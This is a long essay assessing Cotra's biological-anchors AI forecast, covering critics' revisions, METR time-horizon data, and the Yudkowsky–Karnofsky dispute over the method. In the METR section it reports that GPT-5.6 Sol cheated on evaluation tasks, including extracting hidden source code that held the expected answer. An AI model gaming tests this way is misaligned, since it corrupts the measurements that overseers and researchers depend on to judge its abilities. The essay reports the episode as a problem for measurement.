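| Setting | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
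| Halving time from algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Halving time for price of computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's FLOP per second relative to the brain's | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on the short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on genome and evolution together | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Alexander credits Hobbhahn with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn argued that her estimate relied on image models when language models were improving faster, and left out gains from better compilers and other software that helps chips run efficiently. Still, Hobbhahn's best guess amounts to an improvement of only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, about the same as the image-classifier rate Cotra started from.

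Most of the change came from model size. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation. Hobbhahn thought it would need less than the brain, because people learn from limited data, one experience at a time, while a neural network can learn from far more data in parallel. He lowered the figure by one and a half orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula a larger model also needs more training examples, so this cuts the training computation required under the three horizon hypotheses by a factor of about 500. His assumption of faster algorithmic progress cuts it by a further factor of roughly 8 to 30 by 2036, depending on which of Cotra's rates is used for comparison.

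Hobbhahn made one change in the other direction by assuming that the price of computation would fall more slowly. He withdrew it in December 2023, after he accounted for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers use and found that chips had improved faster than he had thought. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

Cotra herself moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022. She raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put 15% on 2030 and 60% on 2050. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the leading ones concerned what a transformative model would have to do:

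- It might be enough to automate most of AI research. AI that made the field progress ten times faster would soon produce the AI scientists she had originally had in mind.
- A model that did this might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons. Programming offers plenty of training data and quick feedback.
- She gave explicit weight to the possibility that enlarging language models to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second, would be enough.

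Lower down, Cotra listed the chance that success would attract more money and researchers and that early AI would help with the research, both of which would make hardware and algorithms improve faster than their past trends. She also corrected the price of computation, and noted that AI had kept improving with scale and had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests. She didn't simply replace her rate of algorithmic progress with a higher one, and her update didn't use the more recent estimates of a doubling every year that a reader asked about.

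Hobbhahn, Cotra and Crox all brought the date forward largely by lowering the requirement, R, and Kokotajlo seems to have done the same. In Alexander's account, Cotra got the requirement roughly right and the growth rates wrong. The people who worked with the model mostly thought both were wrong, and several thought so before the data on language models existed. Their view doesn't show that the requirement was too high, since nobody has yet met it. But an early date from a corrected model is weak evidence for the anchors, because an analyst can reach 2030 with Cotra's requirement or with a requirement thousands of times smaller.

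### Fixed values where ranges belonged

Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution about 22 orders of magnitude wide, but entered single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Hobbhahn objected that this made the model overconfident, because its probability for each year accounted for uncertainty about the training requirement but not about how fast developers were approaching it. He wanted distributions for the rates too, and thought the rates should be able to change over time.

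Alexander agrees, and suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Such an analysis varies each input over its plausible range and records how much the answer changes. Cotra did this informally, by discussing which parameters mattered most and publishing a tool that let readers change them. The simple calculation can give a rough idea of what a more systematic analysis would have found. The ranges below were defensible in 2020. The other inputs stay at Cotra's values, with her spending cap but no cap on algorithmic progress.

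| Input | Range tried | Crossing year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP | 2035 to 2060 | 25 years |
| Halving time from algorithms | 6 to 36 months | 2031 to 2049 | 18 years |
| Halving time for price of computation | 2 to 3 years | 2045 to 2049 | 4 years |
| Doubling time for spending | 1 to 3 years | 2048 to 2049 | 1 year |

The range for algorithms comes from Cotra's own sources. Hernandez and Brown reported a halving time of six months for machine translation, and 36 months is the slow end of Christiano's summary of Grace. An analyst would have found that algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had studied least, mattered almost as much as the compute requirement, which takes up most of her report. This supports nostalgebraist's complaint, which Alexander quotes, that she spent her time on the wrong things, although the requirement still mattered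 most.

But with algorithmic improvement capped at a thousandfold, halving times of 6 months and 36 months both give a date of about 2049. Unless the analyst also varied the cap, they would have missed the problem and concluded that the rate hardly mattered.

Using a distribution for the rate would also have raised the probability of early dates. If Cotra had considered halving times of 6, 16 and 36 months equally likely and set no cap, affordable computation in the fastest case would have reached the middle of her distribution by 2031. It would then have had a 50% chance of being enough, which contributes 17 percentage points to the total. If the other two cases keep her original 9% or 10%, the total is about 23%, more than twice what she published. Giving the fastest case only a one-in-ten chance would have produced about 13% or 14%, so the size of the increase depends on how likely she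 would have considered that case.

Varying inputs separately also misses the possibility that they are all wrong in the same direction. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors were unfortunately in the same direction as the large one. This may not have been bad luck, because when investors become excited about AI, companies buy more chips, train for longer and hire more researchers, so spending, the length of training runs and algorithmic efficiency all increase faster at once. Davidson's model represents some of these connections, and he ran it many times with inputs drawn from ranges, much as Hobbhahn recommended. It still gave a median of 2043. Using ranges does little to correct the median if the forecaster centres them on the wrong values.

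Even today, the uncertainty about algorithmic progress gives a very wide range of dates. Ho's 80% range for that progress runs from 2 to 50 times a year. With Cotra's median requirement, her forecast of physical compute, and no cap on algorithmic progress, a twofold annual gain means that training runs reach the requirement in 2037. A fiftyfold gain every year since 2020 would have made the 2025 training run equivalent to more than 10^35 FLOP, so developers could already have trained a transformative model. They have not, so either algorithms have improved more slowly than that, the requirement is higher than Cotra's median, or the gains measured on existing tasks don't carry over to transformative AI.

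## Whether the brain estimates and time horizons have held up

Alexander thinks the training requirement has held up well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he writes that Cotra's anchors match how far AI has improved since 2020 and how much further it seems to have to go. He isn't worried about the stranger anchors, because the highest and lowest cancel out. The most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average, so he says keeping only that one would barely change the result. He leaves open whether Cotra designed the model well or was lucky.

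### What cancels and what doesn't

Cotra's weights support Alexander on the median date. She gives 35% of the weight to the hypotheses below the medium horizon and another 35% to everything above it, so keeping only the medium horizon changes that date by four years at most.

Keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would leave the median about the same but make the forecast far too confident. The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses probably supply most of the model's 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the most demanding hypotheses are the reason that chance reaches only 78% by 2100.

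Alexander describes the model as averaging several guesses in the hope of getting close to the real value. Averaging works for five thermometers in the same room because their errors are partly independent. Cotra's anchors, however, are rival accounts of what training requires. If the medium-horizon account is right, the evolution figure is wrong, and averaging the two doesn't correct anything.

The three horizon hypotheses and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight, all assume a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. If that number is ten times too high, all four compute requirements are too high.

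Alexander adds that the choice of horizon makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. But the short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. Developers would need 18 years to cross that gap at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cotra's inputs imply, or about seven years at Alexander's 10.7-fold. His correction to the growth rate therefore makes the claim more reasonable, but seven years is still a third of the error he is trying to explain.

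### Cotra's horizon and METR's horizon

Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the idea of "time horizons" and uses METR's measurements to judge the three she proposed. He rules out the "seconds" anchor because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, in February 2026, were close to doing tasks that take a day. He doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, since people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. If that guess is right, he concludes, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least a factor of ten.

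But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, while METR's is the length of task that a trained model can complete. A model trained on short examples could still complete long tasks, just as a pupil who learns arithmetic from one-minute exercises can later fill in a tax return that takes all day.

Under the short-horizon hypothesis, training examples of up to 17 minutes are enough to produce a transformative model. If a model trained on such examples can do a day's work, that supports the hypothesis, but Alexander counts it as evidence against it. Researchers could rule the hypothesis out only by showing that models trained this way stop improving at long tasks, no matter how large the models become.

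Alexander's arithmetic would be doubtful even if the horizons were the same. Cotra's long-horizon range runs from about 12 days to 32 years, so a few weeks or months falls inside it, and three months is a quarter of the range's one-year median. Alexander does warn that the AI Futures figure might look quite different on METR's graph.

### How METR measures task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

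1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where nobody has a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
2. An AI attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the AI may have cheated.
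3. METR fits a curve for the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

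A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the AI with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, because an employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

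### The 2026 measurements

METR (2026) noted in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In March, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the latest time-horizon figure literally. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had guessed how long those would take a person more often than it had for shorter tasks. Since May, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

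| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same test. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

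METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Alexander's "just about to touch one day" was fair in February but went out of date within the year.

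METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

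Even if the doubling time of AI time horizons is reliable, each doubling doesn't represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

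### Inferring the training horizon

METR's results could reveal Cotra's parameter only if task length and the length of training examples rose together, and they need not. Cotra gives an example in which a program has to learn to control a complicated body, and gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the body is difficult, but the program can learn it from short examples. Learning to keep going left takes examples 10,000 steps long, but only a few of them, because the lesson is so simple. With N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

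(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M),

which is close to 1 if N is much larger than M. Similarly, if one training example in 10,000 lasts an hour and the others last a second, the average is 1.4 seconds. A model trained on that mixture might still complete tasks that take a person a week.

Models could also be completing longer tasks because they were trained on longer examples. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. The reward may come only at the end of a long piece of work. An outsider would need to know what mixture of examples the developers used to tell whether the models learned from long examples or carried over skills from short ones.

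The November tests offer weak evidence that slow feedback still matters. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to this kind of work because it can take a long time to learn whether a research idea was good. Cotra expected such skills to need long horizons. But the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which presumably doesn't take months. Unclear feedback may be as much of an obstacle as slow feedback, and Cotra's H represents only slow feedback.

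### Nematodes, kidneys and a computer chip

A critic on LessWrong objected that the amount of computation individual nematodes perform has no bearing on how humans evolved. The critic argued that when nematodes came to dominate the sum, Cotra should have realised that her method no longer measured what it was meant to, and that the middle of the forecast isn't reliable just because the extremes cancel. By the same reasoning, nobody should trust the sensible middle of an economist's growth forecast if its low end depended on the Second Coming and its high end on aliens sharing their technology.

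The objection is partly unfair to Cotra, who used nematodes only as a stand-in for our tiny ancestors. The population figure is still doubtful, because the number of nematodes today is poor evidence of how many such ancestors we had. Cotra also said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

Removing the evolution anchor would make little difference. If its 10% went to the other possibilities in proportion to their weights, the median would move from about halfway up the medium-horizon distribution to about a third of the way up. The critic's main concern is that the same sort of reasoning produced the other anchors. But most of those start from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, which relies on the number of synapses and how often they fire, so a poor guess about ancient populations gives little reason to distrust that estimate.

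David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the essay, made a more serious objection, which Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). It concerns Cotra's step from the brain to an artificial network. She had estimated that artificial systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100 chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

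This matters because Cotra's requirement is the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020, and her model counts algorithmic progress from that year. If somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000, arrived at the same requirement, and counted progress from then, the requirement would have fallen by 2020 by a factor of about 190 at 1.3-fold a year, or 3.5 billion at threefold a year. Without a cap on algorithmic progress, the forecast would be about six years earlier with Cotra's growth rates and nine years earlier with Alexander's. Alexander's correction therefore makes the forecast more sensitive to the year the estimate belongs to, because it assumes that algorithms improve faster.

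Some of Cotra's evidence did date from 2020. She took the amount of training data a model needs, and the ratio of computation to parameters, from networks of the time. She also checked her framework against existing AI, which by her numbers should have been much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee. She saw no obvious conflict with what the models could do, but it is hard to say what would have counted as one. Alexander called Schneider-Joseph's point "sufficiently interesting" to ask whether everybody had missed it. The objection seems right about the adjustment for efficiency, which is a general guess about engineering and not tied to any particular year.

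### The models of 2026 against the requirement

GPT-6 Astra's training run took about 10^27 FLOP. Comparing that figure with Cotra's requirement means multiplying it by the gain from six years of algorithmic progress, and the result depends almost entirely on the rate of that progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Equivalent FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Hypotheses whose medians it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
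| 1.3 (Cotra) | 5×10^27 | none |
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 6×10^28 | lifetime |
| 3 (Alexander) | 7×10^29 | lifetime |
| 10 (Ho's central guess) | 10^33 | lifetime, short horizon |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 2×10^37 | lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

At Alexander's rate, developers have covered nearly seven of the twelve orders of magnitude since GPT-3. By Cotra's formula, 7×10^29 FLOP would train a network about 30% as large as her transformative model, if each example lasted one second. The full-sized model would take 6.5×10^30 FLOP, about nine times as much. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach that in 2027, so the most optimistic version of the short-horizon hypothesis will soon be tested. The medium-horizon median would still be nearly four orders of magnitude away.

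The abilities of current models don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Cotra expected short-horizon training to automate a good deal of office work, including routine coding, online research and booking medical appointments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, does online research and searches for a paediatrician. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve open mathematical problems.

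GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. This fits Cotra's suggestion that earlier attempts at meta-learning failed partly because the models were too small, although the test's games are much simpler than most video games.

On the other hand, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. People might think transformative AI is one order of magnitude away if the mathematics impresses them more, or five if Hong's result does. Alexander's remark that the anchors match how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go" gives no way to choose between these estimates.

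Models that fall short provide a little evidence about how much computation is required. Cotra herself lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, and anyone can now do the same. With threefold algorithmic progress, even discarding the lifetime hypothesis completely would move the median only slightly above the middle of the medium-horizon distribution. With tenfold progress, discarding the short-horizon hypothesis as well would move the median close to the top of that distribution. Both calculations exaggerate the change, because half of a hypothesis's probability lies above its median.

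A failure is also hard to interpret, because Cotra's requirement assumes that developers have suitable data and training environments and a few years to work on the problem. If a model trained with 10^31 FLOP is not transformative, the cause might be its data. A success would set an upper limit on the requirement in physical FLOP, but converting that limit into the compute needed with 2020 algorithms would bring back all the uncertainty in the table.

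A successful training run wouldn't show that the biology was right either. Cotra counts a hypothesis as having worked if the run's computation falls well within the hypothesis's range, even if the training looks nothing like what she described. A run equivalent to 10^34 FLOP would fit both the genome anchor and the medium horizon, because their medians are only a factor of ten apart. The model might also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to genomes or brains.

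## Yudkowsky's objection and the dispute over the method

Nobody can yet check Cotra's estimate of the training requirement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks she should never have made one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues his case through imaginary conversations with forecasters who he thinks all made the same mistake: Moravec in 1988, somebody on the internet in 2006 who has put the computation of all evolution at 10^43 operations, and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

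Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but in his view they have no graph of researchers' knowledge and know almost nothing about how it affects the computing power needed. He says the brain shows only how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

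### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We know roughly how brains and chips use energy, and the two processes have almost nothing in common. Yudkowsky thinks that brains and AI use computation just as differently, and that comparing them seems reasonable only because we understand so little about how either uses it.

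Yudkowsky points to differences between brains and computer chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He also estimates that the brain's computation is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He concludes that a good enough designer could build a mind as powerful as a person's that uses fewer operations than the brain.

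Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, and if it had started to match insects when it used about as much power as an insect. He thought computation had a record like that but power didn't. Models have since kept improving fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computation, which supports his reply. But the reply only justifies measuring computation, and Yudkowsky could accept it and still reject every estimate of how much computation is enough.

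### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to change their methods long before 2050. He gave the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to improve one model's predictions by using much more computation. A forecaster at the time had little reason to expect that AI would soon depend on enormous training runs.

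Yudkowsky poses a dilemma for Cotra's model. If AGI arrives in 2025, researchers may already know how to build it, but then her date is wrong. If it arrives in 2040, they will probably use a method she couldn't have described, and her estimates of parameters and training examples may refer to things the AI doesn't have.

Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra's term for algorithmic progress adequately covers new methods, and he checked it against past progress. If the computation needed halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then be able to match any AI of 2021 if given 50 times the computation. It should also take only about twice the computation to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without the Transformer or anything else invented after 2017. Yudkowsky found this implausible, and Gundlach and colleagues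 later calculated a roughly 77-fold advantage for the Transformer, which supports his view.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent then asks how he can call the estimate uninformative and also say that its date for AGI is too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some force. But he thinks the biological estimate provides very little evidence about when AGI will arrive, and he has other reasons for expecting it sooner.

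He offers a compromise to people who insist on using biology. In 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the least computationally demanding way known to produce a mind. Gradient descent cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude. As researchers learn more, the requirement should keep falling from the computation of all evolution towards that of a single brain. He calls this "a clever argument" and doesn't rely on it himself.

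The compromise is more persuasive than his case for ignoring the estimate. Researchers rarely forget a more efficient method, so the compute requirement should only fall. But it also falls in Cotra's model, so the disagreement is about how fast. Later measurements of algorithmic progress mostly support Yudkowsky on the speed, and a forecaster can correct that while keeping the rest of the model.

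### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky agreed that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model describes. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the model is still useful because it estimates the cost of one very expensive route, and by the time anyone can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. He combined this argument with informal judgement to decide which probabilities he found reasonable.

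| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Transformative AI arriving in 2032 would be consistent with a limit on how late it is likely to come, and a forecaster who expects cheaper routes to appear should expect it to arrive before that limit. But Karnofsky also set a limit on how early it is likely to come, since he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. The cost of an expensive route can't support this second limit, because it doesn't indicate how soon a cheaper one will appear.

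His other reasons were that long tasks might need more computation than anyone could buy by 2036, that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. The first reason comes from the model and looks weaker now that algorithms seem to have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. An arrival in 2032 wouldn't refute his own "at least 10%", but it would favour people such as Kokotajlo, whose median of around 2030 was outside the range Karnofsky could sympathise with.

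The limit on how late AI could arrive also depends on whether the expensive route works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work. Nobody has tested this with a network of 3×10^14 parameters, the size in Cotra's example. But descendants of GPT-3 have advanced far beyond GPT-4, though with many changes to the training, and this progress favours Karnofsky's view.

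Cotra treated the result as a central estimate, so Karnofsky's defence supports his own use of the report better than it supports her median of 2050.

The two also disagreed about the record of earlier forecasts. Yudkowsky cited a joke known as Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, 30 years later. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that some people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less.

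He also thought Moravec deserved more credit. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI in 22 years, and Cotra later predicted it in 32. If it arrives in 2030, the wait will have been about twice as long as Moravec predicted and about a third as long as Cotra predicted. By this measure, Moravec's cruder forecast could end up closer.

### Has there been a paradigm shift?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander says that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has happened. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean something like the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could have described as a better version of what came before. He says performance has mostly kept improving predictably with computation. He sees only two sharp changes in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and the other in the length of tasks AI can complete around 2024. Cotra already knew about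 the first. Alexander attributes the second to test-time compute, and thinks it was too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky had predicted that by 2040 somebody would choose a trend after the fact and claim that everything had followed it. That is a fair criticism of using METR's time horizons to vindicate Cotra, because nobody was measuring them in 2020. It is a much less fair criticism of her forecast of training computation, which she published in advance and was nearly right for 2025.

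Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for an either-or argument. If deep learning succeeds quickly, AGI comes before 2050. If it takes until the 2050s, researchers have thirty years to find something better, and they probably will. The model gives a 46% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2050. If researchers have an even chance of finding a faster route in the remaining 54% of cases, the total rises to 73%.

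The argument is sound, but its strength depends on that second probability, which Yudkowsky doesn't estimate. When Alexander writes that "it turned out to be the first one", he assumes that deep learning will soon produce AGI, which hasn't happened yet.

### What test-time compute changed

The critic on LessWrong who objected to Cotra's nematodes also thinks Alexander dismissed test-time compute too easily. A language model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with 10^11 parameters therefore uses about 2×10^13 FLOP to write a 100-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach models to make good use of this extra computation.

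The critic points out that each new generation of GPT used to take about a hundred times as much training computation as the last, but GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, and the available estimates suggest only 2.5 to 5 times. Yet AI kept improving quickly, and the critic thinks test-time compute explains a huge part of this. The critic writes that test-time compute was "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky had in mind, although it felt like a smaller change than the arrival of the Transformer.

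A commenter replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free, but that pushing it further would soon make an AI more expensive than hiring a person. It therefore couldn't replace larger training runs except on narrow tasks, the commenter said. The commenter also argued that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than ordinary training on text, and that it improved models so quickly partly because developers had started from almost nothing.

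Figures from earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning contributed to the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Over the roughly 2.4 years between the two models, ordinary algorithmic progress of threefold a year would give a gain of about 14 times, and the extra training computation would give another 2.5 to 5 times. Ho, reviewing the evidence, estimates that reasoning adds a roughly tenfold gain on tests of science and mathematics. Measured in orders of magnitude, reasoning would then account for 35% to 40% of the total. This supports the critic on mathematics and science, but the share is probably smaller on tasks where nobody can easily check the answers.

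A single tenfold gain matters much less for Cotra's date. It brings the date forward by about two and a half years at the 2.4-fold annual growth her inputs imply, and by one year at Alexander's 10.7-fold, so Alexander is right that it can't explain an error of twenty years. It would matter more if reasoning had permanently increased the speed of progress, and the change Alexander sees in 2024 is some evidence that it did.

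The commenter's argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because the price of an answer of a given quality has been falling by a factor of about three each year. But developers have kept enlarging their training runs. GPT-6 Astra took 10 to 20 times as much training computation as GPT-5, so test-time compute seems to have supplemented larger training runs without replacing them.

Whether this was a paradigm shift depends on whose definition one uses. Alexander was looking for a change that would make computation the wrong thing to measure. Yudkowsky did predict such changes, but he also counted much smaller ones as paradigm shifts. He wrote that even a "relatively small paradigm shift" would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs by more than half over two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at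 a time. He doubted it would succeed, but it is now common in large language models.

Test-time compute easily meets the lower threshold, as does the threefold annual algorithmic progress that Alexander accepts, which cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of nine over two years. By this definition, missing the paradigm shift and underestimating algorithmic progress are largely the same error, so Alexander has conceded more to Yudkowsky than he seems to think.

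### Judging forecasters by accuracy

The LessWrong critic wants to judge Cotra and Yudkowsky by results, and argues that her forecast was bad and his was much better, so the length and care of her report shouldn't count for anything. A commenter on the critic's post retells an old story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine and marks it with chalk. He charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter thinks any bureaucracy can produce the $5 part, which in this case is a report with equations and graphs.

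The critic has a more specific complaint about the method. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If a calculation multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error in the result is a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

But this works only if each number has some connection to the truth. If one of them is meaningless, the result is too, and averaging it with other meaningless results doesn't help. The disagreement is about how wrong the biological numbers could be. At Cotra's growth rate, an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves her date by about eight years, and the forecast could still be useful. Yudkowsky and the critic see no reason to expect the error to be that small.

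Accuracy is a good standard but hard to apply here, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and Yudkowsky deliberately gave no median. He did say that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, which is consistent with current forecasts, but that is a much easier prediction to get right than a specific year.

His more specific statements have a mixed record. In 1999 he thought the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control was 2020, an error he mentions in the essay. He later made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030, though *Biological Anchors* describes the odds as not totally serious. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly" long to arrive. Cotra's forecast of training computation, by contrast, was nearly right.

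### Did social pressure choose the date?

A commenter on Alexander's essay offered a different explanation for the error, suggesting that social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

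As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra later changed her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her. She said her 2022 update came mostly from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. The commenter saw the same pattern in Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% and later raised his estimate. Both changes came before ChatGPT, which the commenter admitted caused the biggest shift in opinion of the period. Yudkowsky had hinted at something similar in 2021, when he joked that adjustable inputs had helped the model produce a forecast exactly thirty years away.

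Alexander replied that he found the idea less plausible the more he looked into it. Cotra had little freedom to choose a different number because Hernandez and Brown had written the only usable study of algorithmic progress, and most of her other inputs were about right. Even if she had rounded their rate in the other direction, her forecast date would still have been far too late.

The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model in 2020 could therefore have given an earlier date.

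The commenter is right that Cotra had room to adjust the answer. Even Hernandez and Brown's paper contained a much faster rate, for translation, and her distribution for the training requirement left far more room. But this doesn't show that she adjusted the answer.

Cotra slowed the rate of algorithmic progress and increased the size of the model, which made the date later. But she also made it earlier by forecasting far higher spending than superforecasters did two years later. Somebody who wanted to sound respectable would probably have chosen a lower number. A critic could still say that she balanced a bold input with cautious ones, but the charge fits almost any set of inputs, as the commenter partly acknowledged by calling it hard to falsify.

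The direction of any social pressure on Cotra also depends on whose approval she is supposed to have wanted. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky raised the subject again in 2025, recalled that many people close to Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner than she did. One commenter had run an exercise in 2017 with eight researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the middle of their median dates was 2034. Pressure from people like these would have moved her date earlier, while pressure from the wider world, where most people thought the whole subject absurd, would have moved it later.

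### What the failure teaches about forecasting

Alexander thinks the project should give people more faith in forecasting, because correcting two inputs turns the 2020 forecast into one that would still seem valuable six years later.

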